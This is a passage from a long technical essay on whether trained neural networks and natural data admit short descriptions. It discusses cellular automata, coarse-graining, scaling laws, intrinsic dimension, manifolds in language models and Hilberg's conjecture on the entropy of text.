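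The results also depended on how Wolfram trained the arrays. For a lifetime of 30 steps, he tried a second procedure, which at each stage tested every possible switch and made the one that helped most. Starting from a uniform array, it reached an orderly solution by what he calls a very "mechanical" path. Random mutation had produced messy arrays for the same task, so some of the mess came from the way the program searched. The second procedure isn't generally better, since on the function task it got stuck from almost every starting point. Engineers train large networks with calculus, which is closer to the second procedure because it chooses helpful changes, though they also add randomness.

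Surviving for exactly 50 steps is also an odd thing to learn. The target is one outcome from one starting row, so any solution that happens to produce it succeeds, with no other cases on which it could fail. A language model has to predict an enormous variety of passages, including new ones, which leaves much less room for solutions that just happen to work, though perhaps still some. Wolfram's function task is a better test because it has several training examples, but it is still tiny.

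It is also unclear what irreducibility means for a computation of fixed length. In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld use a definition that concerns behaviour as the number of steps grows without limit. A network that produces one word in 96 blocks of layers stops after those blocks, and anyone with the weights can get the answer by running it. Irreducibility here could only mean that no method gets the answer much faster than running the 96 blocks. The concept fits better when a model writes a long text and each word depends on all the words it has already produced.

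The 50-step experiment, like the sine-curve network of Hasson and colleagues, shows that training can produce a complicated system for a task with a simple solution. But the simple solution doesn't help explain a particular trained array, because the array works differently.

Wolfram's two essays seem at first to contradict each other. In 2023 he held that a trainable system can do little irreducible computation, and in 2024 that trained systems contain a great deal of it. He even argues that irreducibility makes training possible, because it gives changes such varied effects that some change nearly always frees the search when it is stuck.

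The two can be reconciled if writing an essay is a regular task that a network carries out with small pieces of irreducible computation that happen to suit it. To predict an irreducible process, however, the network would have to carry out one particular long computation, and Wolfram thinks gradual changes are unlikely to produce it.

Even so, the essays suggest opposite conclusions about compressibility. If language has undiscovered regularities, someone may eventually write a much shorter program with nearly the same outputs as a language model. The 2024 argument implies only that such a program would not describe the steps the network takes to get its results, so it isn't evidence against the program's existence.

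### Predictable summaries of unpredictable rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that irreducibility is an obstacle only to predicting every detail. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. They do this by coarse-graining, which replaces detailed states with a few summary variables whose future values depend only on their present values.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grain a cellular automaton by dividing the row into blocks of N cells and choosing a table that turns each possible block into one coarse cell. They then look for a second rule for the coarse cells. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining must give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the second rule for one step.

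Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's arrays, produces random-looking patterns. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and each block becomes a coarse cell that is black only when all three cells are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. This works because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells in the row before. A long black stretch therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three ever forms.

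This summary is exact, but it leaves out nearly everything. If the starting cells are black or white at random, a coarse cell is black after three steps only if nine neighbouring cells all started black, which has a chance of one in 512. The summary soon becomes almost entirely white and carries no information about the smaller patterns that continue underneath.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. They suspect that they lacked computing power, because the number of possible summaries grows extremely fast with block size. For summaries that use only black and white, there are 65,534 possibilities with blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10^38 with blocks of seven.

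A later algorithm discards most unsuitable summaries early. Song and Grochow (2020) used it in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* to search for every case in which one elementary rule summarises another, with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new cases, all with blocks of five or six cells. They left open how to prove that no others exist.

The figure of 240 also includes some very weak successes. Rule 110, the one with a proof of irreducibility, reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This works because the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row, so a summary that marks this block as black and every other block as white is all white after that row. Rule 54, another rule with intricate behaviour, also reduces to rule 0.

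Two other cases are more informative. Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic, reduces to a three-colour automaton whose colours correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied a 14-colour automaton that can carry out any computation. Its design leaves some outcomes open, and when they filled these in suitably, it reduced to a four-colour automaton in which nothing changes. This smaller automaton captures three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. So a short, quick rule can predict some aspects of a system that is irreducible in detail.

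Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and writes that the laws of physics describe such pockets. As an example from machine learning, he mentions the smooth curves researchers get when they plot the loss over a training run. He questions whether the pockets will coincide with what people want to know. A network might have some regular collective behaviour, like the brain waves in an EEG recording, that reveals little about how it processes information.

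The results on automata partly support this doubt. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a rule often allows several summaries, but a researcher can choose only among those. Someone studying the small patterns in rule 146 would learn nothing about them from the summary that follows rule 128. Coarse-graining therefore shows that irreducible systems can have useful short descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular behaviour of a particular network.

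### Short rules that need long models

In all of these cases, a person tries to predict a simple program. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to do this instead. They generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times to each, and had the models predict the final row from the first. They did this for three rules and estimated the structural information and time-bounded entropy of each rule's data.

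For rule 15, the models soon predicted as well as possible, and the data held little time-bounded entropy or structural information. After 48 steps, each cell has the colour that started 48 places to its left, so the models only had to learn a shift. For rule 30, the models made no progress. The final rows had as much time-bounded entropy as random rows, and no structural information. For rule 54, the models improved slowly throughout training, and the data held a lot of structural information and moderate entropy.

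Rules 30 and 54 are almost the same. Rule 30 gives a cell the colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Rule 54 gives a cell its own previous colour, reversed if either neighbour is black. Each rule can be written in eight bits, yet models found nothing to learn in data from Rule 30 and plenty in data from Rule 54. The length of the rule that generates the data is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model that a network needs.

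In this experiment, the process that looked most random left no trace in the network, although one might expect irreducible processes to fill it with complicated structure. Rule 54, which is partly predictable, produced a large model. Its patterns contain moving structures that persist and collide. Finzi and colleagues also cite *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang et al., 2024), which reported that training on rules of this intricate kind helped networks more on later tasks than training on other elementary rules did.

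How hard rule 30 is to predict depends on the number of steps ahead. When Finzi and colleagues used eight steps instead of 48, a network learned to predict the final row from the first as well as possible. It kept falling short when predicting the first row from the final one.

In a further experiment, they applied rule 30 for four steps to rows of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells. The network had to infer the hidden cells from the parts of the final row it had already seen. It learned to do this when only a few were hidden, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with their number, as it would if the network were trying every combination. The structural information was higher with a few cells hidden than with none. The network had to learn how to infer cells that the program generating the data only had to delete.

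Another experiment with rule 54 shows most directly how a short law can lead to a long model. The simplest way to predict the final row is to apply the rule repeatedly. A program that does this is very short, but it takes many steps. A network with too little computation to carry them out can still improve its predictions by learning which structures tend to form, how fast they move and what happens when two collide. It can then estimate where they will end up without simulating every step, but a catalogue of these structures and collisions is much longer than the eight-bit rule.

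Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of model on this task. One predicted the final row directly, and the other, the looped model, could compute the intermediate rows in turn. With little computation, the direct model gave the shorter two-part code. As its computation increased, its predictions improved and its structural information grew, so it was learning a longer program. Above a certain amount of computation, the looped model suddenly began to give the shorter code, and both the code length and the structural information dropped sharply.

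Finzi and colleagues think the looped model had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it repeatedly, while the direct model had to rely on ever more detailed knowledge of the structures. This is an inference from how the code lengths changed, but the drop itself is hard to explain unless a much shorter program became usable once there was enough computation to run it.

Simple laws can therefore require large models, as AlphaZero's chess weights already suggested. With rule 54, Finzi and colleagues also found that the description got shorter when they relaxed the limit on computation. The same rule generated all the data, so the extra length came from the limit on what the model could compute. So even if the world has simple laws, the networks trained on it need not have short descriptions, except perhaps as programs that take far too long to run.

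A similar drop is unlikely with natural data. Finzi and colleagues call the case of rule 54 uncommon, because the simulation took little enough computation for a network to carry out. For natural data and realistic amounts of computation, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. Even if the laws of physics are short, a language model could not predict the next word of a novel by simulating the author's brain and surroundings from those laws. It has to rely on something like the catalogue of structures and collisions.

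A catalogue must be longer when there are more kinds of structure worth knowing about. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, in which small patterns stay still, blink, travel or emit other patterns. They argue, but have not proved, that the number of patterns useful for prediction keeps growing with the size of the board, although the rule never changes.

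## The view that natural data have simple structure that networks find

Trained networks can label new images well. They couldn't if the labels in their training data had nothing to do with what the images showed, so that data must have some structure. Some researchers go further and claim that natural data are simple enough for a network to capture with a short description. They argue from physics and from the way networks are built, and cite measurements suggesting that photographs vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

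### Most rules cannot be learned

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, counts the ways to sort nine-pixel black-and-white images into two classes. There are 2^9 = 512 such images, so there are 2^512, or about 10^154, ways to sort them. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, consider greyscale photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. There are 256^1,000,000 possible photographs, and an arbitrary rule for recognising cats would have to list a probability for each one. Yet networks with thousands or millions of weights recognise cats quite well.

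Examples would not help anyone learn a rule picked at random from all possible ways of labelling images as cat or not cat. However many labelled images an algorithm has seen, half of the rules that fit them label a new image as a cat. Every algorithm therefore gets 50% of unseen images right, averaged over all rules. Computer scientists call this a no free lunch theorem.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, connect the theorem to description length. A network that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them. Blier and Ollivier's network compressed 199,000 bits of digit labels to 4,100 bits, and the chance of compressing random labels that far is below 2^−194,000. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, on a large enough set of random labels, almost certainly no network of limited size does appreciably better than guessing.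 They also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, to far fewer bits than random labels would need.

The counting argument proves that natural data are far from random, but not that they are simple. The list of probabilities for million-pixel photographs would have about 10^2,400,000 entries, and a rule that fills a terabyte is tiny compared with that, as is one that fills a page. Lillicrap and Kording could accept the argument and still hold that the world contains many gigabytes of peculiarities. Small sets of labels can't show whether natural data are simple either. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so its labels hold at most about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, however complicated the world is.

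### Reasons from physics

Roberts, a physicist, attributes the simplicity of physics to what he calls sparsity, meaning that a theory has far fewer parameters than there are experiments it can predict. He starts with a system of N parts in which any group of parts may interact, then adds restrictions that the real world seems to obey.

| Restriction | Parameters for N parts | For 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
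| None | 2^N | about 10^30 |
| At most four parts interact at once | about N^4/24 | about 4 million |
| The parts lie in a row and only neighbours interact | about N | about 100 |
| Every pair of neighbours interacts in the same way | does not grow with N | 1 |

Physicists call the third restriction locality and the fourth a symmetry. Lin and colleagues apply both to data, using the example of a microphone that records air pressure at a series of moments. They write the logarithm of each possible recording's probability as a polynomial in the pressures. The equations of physics rarely need polynomials above the fourth degree. For 1,000 moments, a polynomial of degree two has about half a million coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, a few thousand remain, and if the same coefficients also apply at every moment, three are enough.

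They also argue that nature produces data in stages. In a simplified account of a pet photograph, the first stage determines whether the animal is a cat or a dog, the second its colouring and posture, the third how light from it reaches the camera, and the last its position and background. Each stage needs only a modest number of parameters, and a network with many layers can undo the stages one at a time.

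Lin and colleagues prove that adding layers can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. A network with a single layer between input and output needs at least 2^n units to multiply n numbers together, while a deeper network needs about four for each multiplication. For 20 numbers, that is more than a million units compared with about 80. Both networks compute the same function, so a network can be large because its design is unsuitable or because its task is difficult.

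These arguments work best for data that come straight from a simple physical system. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that if the data omit some of the system's variables, the rest generally look complicated. A photograph leaves out most of a scene, and a text leaves out nearly everything that led its author to write it. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, though still much closer to natural data than to random functions. This is again only the weaker claim that the data aren't random.

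One of their examples is a million-pixel image of a galaxy. The 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics determine how probable each such image is. But nobody could calculate those probabilities by simulating a galaxy particle by particle. As with rule 54, a model of the data may therefore need to be long even though the underlying law is short.

Lin and colleagues also give the example of asking several artists to draw a cute kitten. The instruction is short, but the drawings vary widely because each artist makes many random choices. They add that even the artists' stored knowledge of cats is "modest in size", but give no estimate. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that such knowledge may take up megabytes for each kind of object, so Lin and colleagues are assuming an answer to the point in dispute.

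Roberts suggests that physics might look simpler than the world is because people are small and can only experiment on what is near them, so their theories describe local patterns. People never compare a large share of a system's parts at once in an experiment. Something similar may be true of the tasks people give to networks. But networks can memorise random labels for random images, which no person could do, so the patterns a network uses need not be ones that people would notice.

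Roberts still expects trained networks to have a simple description in terms of something other than their weights. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion weights, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Roberts regards these as the wrong variables, much as the positions of molecules are the wrong variables for describing the weather. He is hopeful because the networks could not work at all unless their tasks had structure. But the theory he proposes averages over random starting weights, so it describes typical networks of a given design and doesn't explain what one particular trained network has learned.

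### Whether networks prefer simple patterns

Even if a simple rule exists, training may not find it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) accepts that the functions people care about are a tiny fraction of all functions, but argues that how networks find them is the more interesting problem. Hasson and colleagues' network fitted a sine curve without learning the formula, and most of Wolfram's arrays did not arrive at the neat solution to their task. Lin and colleagues warn that when a network is trained on data from a simple law, its weights may not reveal the law.

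Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks are biased towards simple patterns even before training. They used many untrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, each with random weights, to generate ten-digit binary sequences. Sequences that repeated a short pattern came up exponentially more often than irregular ones. In trained copies, the bias towards repetition was even stronger.

They then tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version favoured simple sequences more than the small versions did.

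Goldblum and colleagues also tried image networks on data that were not images. They took tables of data on flight delays, clicks on adverts and other subjects, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks treat neighbouring pixels as related, which makes no sense for the columns of a table. The networks still predicted well, and they could be compressed so far that their small size alone guaranteed an error rate on new cases close to the one observed.

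This is good evidence that networks tend to learn a simple pattern when the data contain one. It is weaker evidence about natural text, because a network biased toward simple patterns can still store arbitrary facts that improve its predictions. Networks also can't use every simple pattern. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would work well on new cases.

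### A few elements in many combinations

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC reasoning puzzles, has a broader explanation of why learning works, which he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few pieces of coloured glass, and Chollet thinks the world similarly looks endlessly new but consists of a few basic elements of meaning that repeat and combine. In his view, much of intelligence consists of finding these elements in past experience and reusing them in new situations.

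If he is right, a short list of elements could describe a huge variety of situations. With 1,000 elements, there are 10^30 ways to fill ten places in a row, and specifying any one of them takes only about 100 bits. But the list does not determine which combinations occur. Nobody could work out from the alphabet that "balloon" is a word, let alone what it means. Similarly, a network that has learned common elements such as rubber, clowns and the colour red still has to learn that they go with balloons. The hypothesis therefore supports a short description only where the combinations also follow rules.

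### How many dimensions images have

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. The number of independent directions in which the data vary is called their intrinsic dimension. For example, an image made of 150,528 numbers is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. If a camera photographs a cup rotating on a turntable under constant lighting, only the cup's angle changes, so the photographs lie on a closed curve in that space and their intrinsic dimension is one.

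Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, cite two observations in favour of the hypothesis. Every photograph has many close neighbours, such as versions with slightly different brightness or contrast. Pixels chosen at random almost never form a recognisable picture.

To estimate the intrinsic dimension, they measured the distances between neighbouring images. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, a circle of twice the radius contains four times as many. In a solid, a sphere of twice the radius contains eight times as many, and in d dimensions the factor is 2^d. When d is large, the number of neighbours grows so quickly with distance that the nearest ones are all almost equally far away. For an image whose j-th nearest neighbour is at distance T_j, the estimate from k neighbours is

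m = 1 / [the average of log(T_k/T_j) for j = 1 to k − 1].

The estimate is 1.3 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and 7.4 for three at distances 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates from many images by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. They repeated this with different numbers of neighbours, from 3 to 20.

| Image set | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension |
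|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of dogs made by a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. When they let only ten of the numbers vary, the estimates settled near ten. This check is not possible for real photographs, and they acknowledge that they cannot be sure the images lie near a surface at all. The ImageNet estimates are probably too low, because Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, found that estimates of this kind are fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too small beyond that. But even a dimension several times 43 would be a tiny fraction of the 150,528 values in each image.

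Networks benefit from the low dimension of natural images. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. Pictures that varied in more dimensions took more training examples to reach the same accuracy, while adding pixels by enlarging the pictures made hardly any difference. Real image sets with higher dimension also mostly needed more examples.

### From a low dimension to a short description

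The dimension of a surface is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. It doesn't limit how long a description of the surface itself has to be. A single curve can pass through a million randomly chosen points, and a precise description of the curve would have to record where they all are. The earlier table of 10,000 unrelated facts has only one input, the person's number, but it holds 200,000 bits. A surface with few dimensions can have any number of folds, and the correct output can change arbitrarily from one fold to the next.

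Sharma and Kaplan worked out how large a network would have to be. Suppose that it divides a surface with d dimensions into small cubes with sides of length s, and uses a separate approximation in each. Covering the surface takes about s^−d cubes, so the number of weights N grows in the same proportion. If the correct output varies smoothly and the approximation in each cube is a flat one, the error is proportional to s^2 and the squared error to s^4. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d),

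loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(d/4) times as many weights, which is 32 times as many at d = 20 and 1,024 times at d = 40. For the lowest and highest estimates of ImageNet's dimension, the factors are about 90 and 1,700. So the low dimension makes learning possible, but an accurate network may still have to be very large.

The relation assumes that there is so much training data that only the number of weights limits the network. The network must also be piecewise linear, as many common designs are, meaning that it joins flat pieces together. The loss must be the squared error or the usual loss for predicted probabilities, counting only the part that a better model could remove. The correct output must vary smoothly and depend on all d directions in no particularly simple way. If it has a simpler form, the loss can fall faster, so Sharma and Kaplan treat the relation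 as a lower limit on how fast the loss falls.

The last assumption matters most here because people who think natural data have simple structure would reject it. To test it, a researcher can fit the loss to N^−α, which implies a dimension of 4/α, and compare that with the dimension measured from neighbours. An implied dimension well below the measured one would be a sign of extra structure.

Sharma and Kaplan first tried this on artificial data. They created "teacher" networks with random weights, let between 2 and 19 of their inputs vary, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The implied and measured dimensions agreed closely. The two dimensions also agreed for small networks trained on CIFAR-10, but that comparison is less reliable because those networks had begun to overfit.

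The labels of photographs may have extra structure despite this agreement. Each teacher had about 373,000 weights, but a computer drew them all at random, so a short program with the right seed could reproduce any teacher exactly. The students' loss still fell slowly. A slow fall therefore shows how training approximates a function, and a much shorter description may exist that training doesn't find.

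The loss of GPT-type language models falls as N^−0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in GPT-2. If the relation held exactly at 90 dimensions, halving the loss would take six million times as many weights, whereas the observed rate requires about 9,000 times as many. Language may therefore have structure that the networks exploit, although Sharma and Kaplan say that the design of transformers or an oversimplification in their theory could also explain the gap.

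If a task splits into independent parts whose results add up, a network can learn each part separately, and only the part with the most dimensions limits how fast the loss falls as the network grows. A 40-dimensional task that splits into four independent ten-dimensional parts would need only about six times as many weights to halve the loss, instead of 1,024 times. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this by training student networks to match the sum of two teacher networks' outputs, one with three inputs and one with six. The students' loss fell about as fast as the six-input teacher alone would allow. This strongly supports one part of Chollet's idea, since a task made of separable parts takes far fewer weights to learn, but it doesn't show how much of language separates in this way.

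### Shapes inside language models

Text becomes points in space only when a model turns it into numbers, so researchers studying language look for surfaces inside the model. The first layer of a language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the embeddings lie on a smooth surface by counting how many other tokens lay within a given distance of each token. On a smooth surface, the count grows as a fixed power of the distance, and that power is the surface's dimension. A sudden change in the power means that the surface has a sharp point or a junction nearby, or that it curves very strongly, but the test does not show which.

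The test rejected the hypothesis of a smooth surface at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 40 of the 32,016 tokens of Mistral 7B, a larger model. Two other models gave similar results. These are small fractions, but passing the test does not show that the surface is smooth around the other tokens. The estimated dimensions are more informative because they vary widely. Close to the token, the estimate is 20 or less for a quarter of GPT-2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter, so no single dimension describes them all.

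Several of the irregular tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause some of the irregularities, which would fit Lillicrap and Kording's view that the world is full of special cases. But the embeddings represent single tokens without context. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can carry over into a model's output under certain conditions, and they leave it to later experiments to test whether such tokens make answers less stable.

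The surface may instead consist of many smooth pieces, each with its own dimension, a possibility that *Manifold Bandits* (2026) draws from other recent work on language models. The manifold hypothesis would then hold within each piece. A full description would have to cover every piece and how they join, so its length would depend on the number of pieces.

Researchers have also found orderly shapes deeper inside models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input consists of tokens. Its average internal states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the state for one count with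 that for another, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

They could also explain how the model uses the curve. The model has a second curve for the width of the line. Attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, rotate one curve against the other so that the two match when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Several heads respond to different distances, and together they estimate the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

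Gurnee and colleagues first described the count with ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The features were accurate, but they split one curve into many pieces and interactions, which the paper calls a "complexity tax". So some of this network's apparent complexity came from how researchers described it. But finding the simpler description took them a lot of time, even though they knew in advance which quantity to look for. Counting characters also follows a short rule, unlike most facts about balloons. The researchers expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

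*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes curves for other concepts, including colours and temperatures. Moving a model's internal state along one of these curves changed the model's answers smoothly. The paper links the curves to symmetries in the statistics of text. For example, Monday relates to Tuesday much as Thursday relates to Friday. This is a linguistic version of the symmetry that Lin and colleagues found in physics, which suggests that at least some of their argument extends to text.

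Simple shapes can combine in complicated ways. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution of numbers. Each quantity traces a curve when the other stays fixed. If the two combined by addition, these curves would be enough to predict the whole surface, but the prediction didn't match the surface the models used. A full description must therefore also include how the two quantities interact.

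Estimates of the overall dimension also differ. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 dimensions in six small language models, including versions of GPT-2, while Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a GPT-2 model about the size of the smallest of these. Their relation requires at least 53 dimensions to account for how the loss falls, so either the lower estimate is wrong or the relation doesn't apply to language models. The estimate also depends on the choice of text. Sharma and Kaplan found only about seven dimensions within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so a low figure may describe one topic or style and leave out the differences between texts that make up much of what a language model has to learn.

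### Directions shared between networks

If different networks find the same simple structure, their weights might have something in common. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, compared more than 1,200 models, always within one architecture. They included 500 image networks, 50 versions of the language model LLaMA-8B and 500 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt the language model Mistral 7B to new tasks. In each group, a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the weights. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that networks of the same architecture converge on a shared region with few dimensions, largely regardless of their data or starting weights. (The idea of natural abstractions makes a similar claim about concepts.)

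The result is least surprising for the adapters, because all 500 modify the same trained model. The comparison also includes some networks that started from different random weights, for which the result would be more surprising, since even networks that compute the same function can have very different weights. Kaushik and colleagues also offer a mathematical analysis, but they say it only shows when researchers could estimate a shared region reliably and does not prove that one exists.

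A shared region would shorten the description of a large collection of networks more than the description of a single network. Someone storing 500 networks could write down the shared directions once, then list each network's coordinates along them. Someone storing one network would have to write down all the same directions just for that network. Because networks trained on different data share these directions, whatever a network has learned from its own data must be in its coordinates or in the part of its weights that the directions don't capture.

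## Whether the learnable structure in natural data runs out

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the world is full of peculiarities worth knowing. If they are right, each new batch of text should contain more peculiarities, and the best model of the text should keep growing. If natural data instead follow a limited set of patterns, the best model should almost stop growing once it contains them. Researchers can try to test these views by measuring how the length of the best model changes with the amount of data.

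### Three ways for knowledge to grow

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define the predictive information in a sequence as the number of bits that its past provides about its entire future. They split the entropy of N observations, which is the average number of bits it takes to record them, into two parts:

S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N).

S₀ is the unpredictability per observation that no amount of experience removes, such as that of the next coin flip. S₁(N) grows more slowly than N, and Bialek and colleagues show that it equals the predictive information. S₁(N) may level off, grow with the logarithm of N, or grow as a power of N.

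The logarithm appears when the source has a fixed number of unknown parameters. The error in an estimate halves when the number of observations quadruples, so each quadrupling adds one bit to what an observer knows about each parameter. For K parameters and large N, this gives

S₁(N) ≈ (K/2) log₂ N.

For a coin with an unknown bias, K is 1, and the predictive information after a million flips is about ten bits, the same as the model of the 70% coin needed. With 100 parameters, it is about 1,000 bits after a million observations and 2,000 bits after a trillion, so a million times as much data only doubles it. If predictive information grows as the square root of N instead, the same increase in data multiplies it by 1,000.

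Bialek and colleagues illustrated the three cases with simulated chains of a billion magnetic units, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring units influenced each other with a fixed strength. The predictive information stayed constant as the observed stretch got longer, because only the last unit helped to predict the next. In the second, the strength took a new random value every 400,000 units. Longer stretches allowed a more precise estimate of the current value, and the predictive information grew with the logarithm of the length. In the third, distant units also influenced each other, usually more weakly the further apart they were. Longer stretches revealed ever weaker influences, and the predictive information grew as a power of the length.

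Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language resembles the last chain. Even if it does, most of what an observer records would be useless for prediction. If each observation takes one bit to record and N observations contain √N bits of predictive information, a million observations contain 1,000 useful bits (0.1%), and a trillion contain a million (0.0001%).

Predictive information also determines how fast a perfect learner improves. After N observations, such a learner needs more bits to encode the next one than it would after unlimited data, and the excess equals the rate at which S₁ grows. With K parameters, the excess is about 0.72K/N bits. Under the square-root law, it falls only as 1/√N. An endless supply of learnable detail would therefore make a learner's loss fall slowly, as a small power of the amount of data, which is how language models' loss does fall. But a poor learner also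 improves slowly, so a network's loss curve alone can't prove that the supply is endless.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Around 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of n characters of text follows a power law, growing roughly as √n. He used Claude Shannon's results from the 1950s on how predictable English is. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), Hilberg saw a dozen data points lying close to a straight line, and the data stopped at 100 characters. Taken literally, the conjecture implies that a long enough text becomes almost perfectly predictable, since the entropy per character, √n/n, shrinks towards zero. The usual version now includes a constant rate of unpredictability, S₀, and applies the power law only to S₁.

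The evidence has improved since then. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) cites estimates from a compression program that predicts each symbol from the few before it. In collections of about a billion words, S₁ grew roughly as the 0.8th power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplied S₁ by about 1.74. The exponent was similar across languages, including those that don't use an alphabet.

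A compression program can only put an upper limit on entropy, though, and one that learns slowly can produce a power law even when the data does not follow one. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) describes a control for this, an artificial source with a fixed number of parameters, in which the information that one block shares with the next grows logarithmically. Lempel-Ziv compression gave estimates that grew roughly as a power law for both text and the artificial source. A different code gave a power law for text and a logarithm for the artificial source.

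This is fair evidence that text has more to learn than a small set of parameters could supply. It doesn't rule out a very large set, because the (K/2) log₂ N formula applies only when there is plenty of data for each parameter. Bialek and colleagues note that real learning tasks may have so many parameters that nobody ever has that much data.

### An endless table of facts

Dębowski proved that predictive information must grow as a power of text length if texts keep describing an endless list of facts, none of which a reader could work out from the others, and mention those facts with power-law frequencies. He also proved that if predictive information grows in this way, the number of distinct words must too, at least if a word is broadly defined as a string that recurs often enough.

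These theorems limit the number of independent facts in a long text to roughly the number of distinct words, which in practice is about n^0.8 for a text of n words. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) describes them as an impossibility result for this reason. They don't prove that text contains an endless supply of facts. The true number of facts in natural language might grow much more slowly than the limit, and nobody knows how fast it grows.

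The Santa Fe process, a simple invented source, shows what power-law growth does and doesn't require. It starts with a recorded coin toss for each whole number, so fact 7 might be heads and fact 8 tails. It then generates a text of statements such as "fact 7 is heads", choosing each fact at random and always giving its recorded value. The k-th most common fact comes up with probability proportional to k^−1.25. A million statements mention about 85,000 different facts, and a trillion about 5.4 billion. Each fact's value is unpredictable the first time it appears and perfectly predictable afterwards.

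The best model of this text therefore keeps growing as the text gets longer. After a trillion statements it has to hold 5.4 billion random bits, or about 670 megabytes, which no rule can shorten. Yet a few sentences are enough to explain completely how the text works. Dębowski concludes that it is inaccurate to treat Hilberg's law as a sign of complex structure, because "Large memory does not necessitate complex structure". The phrase tables that Halevy and colleagues described also have to be long, even though the way they work is easy to explain.

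The facts may be about language rather than the world. Nobody could guess from knowing about dogs that English calls them "dogs", so a model has to store thousands of such arbitrary words, along with the names of people and places. Dębowski suggests that this may be enough to explain Hilberg's law. He adds that the two explanations are compatible if the vocabulary and the knowledge people express with it contain similar amounts of information.

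### When accuracy requires storing rare cases

In the Santa Fe process, a model that forgets rare facts makes more mistakes. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring kinds of case it has seen only once. He assumed the data contain many kinds of case, some common and some rare, each with its own label, and that the learner doesn't know in advance how common each kind is. The loss is proportional to the number of kinds seen once multiplied by their average frequency.

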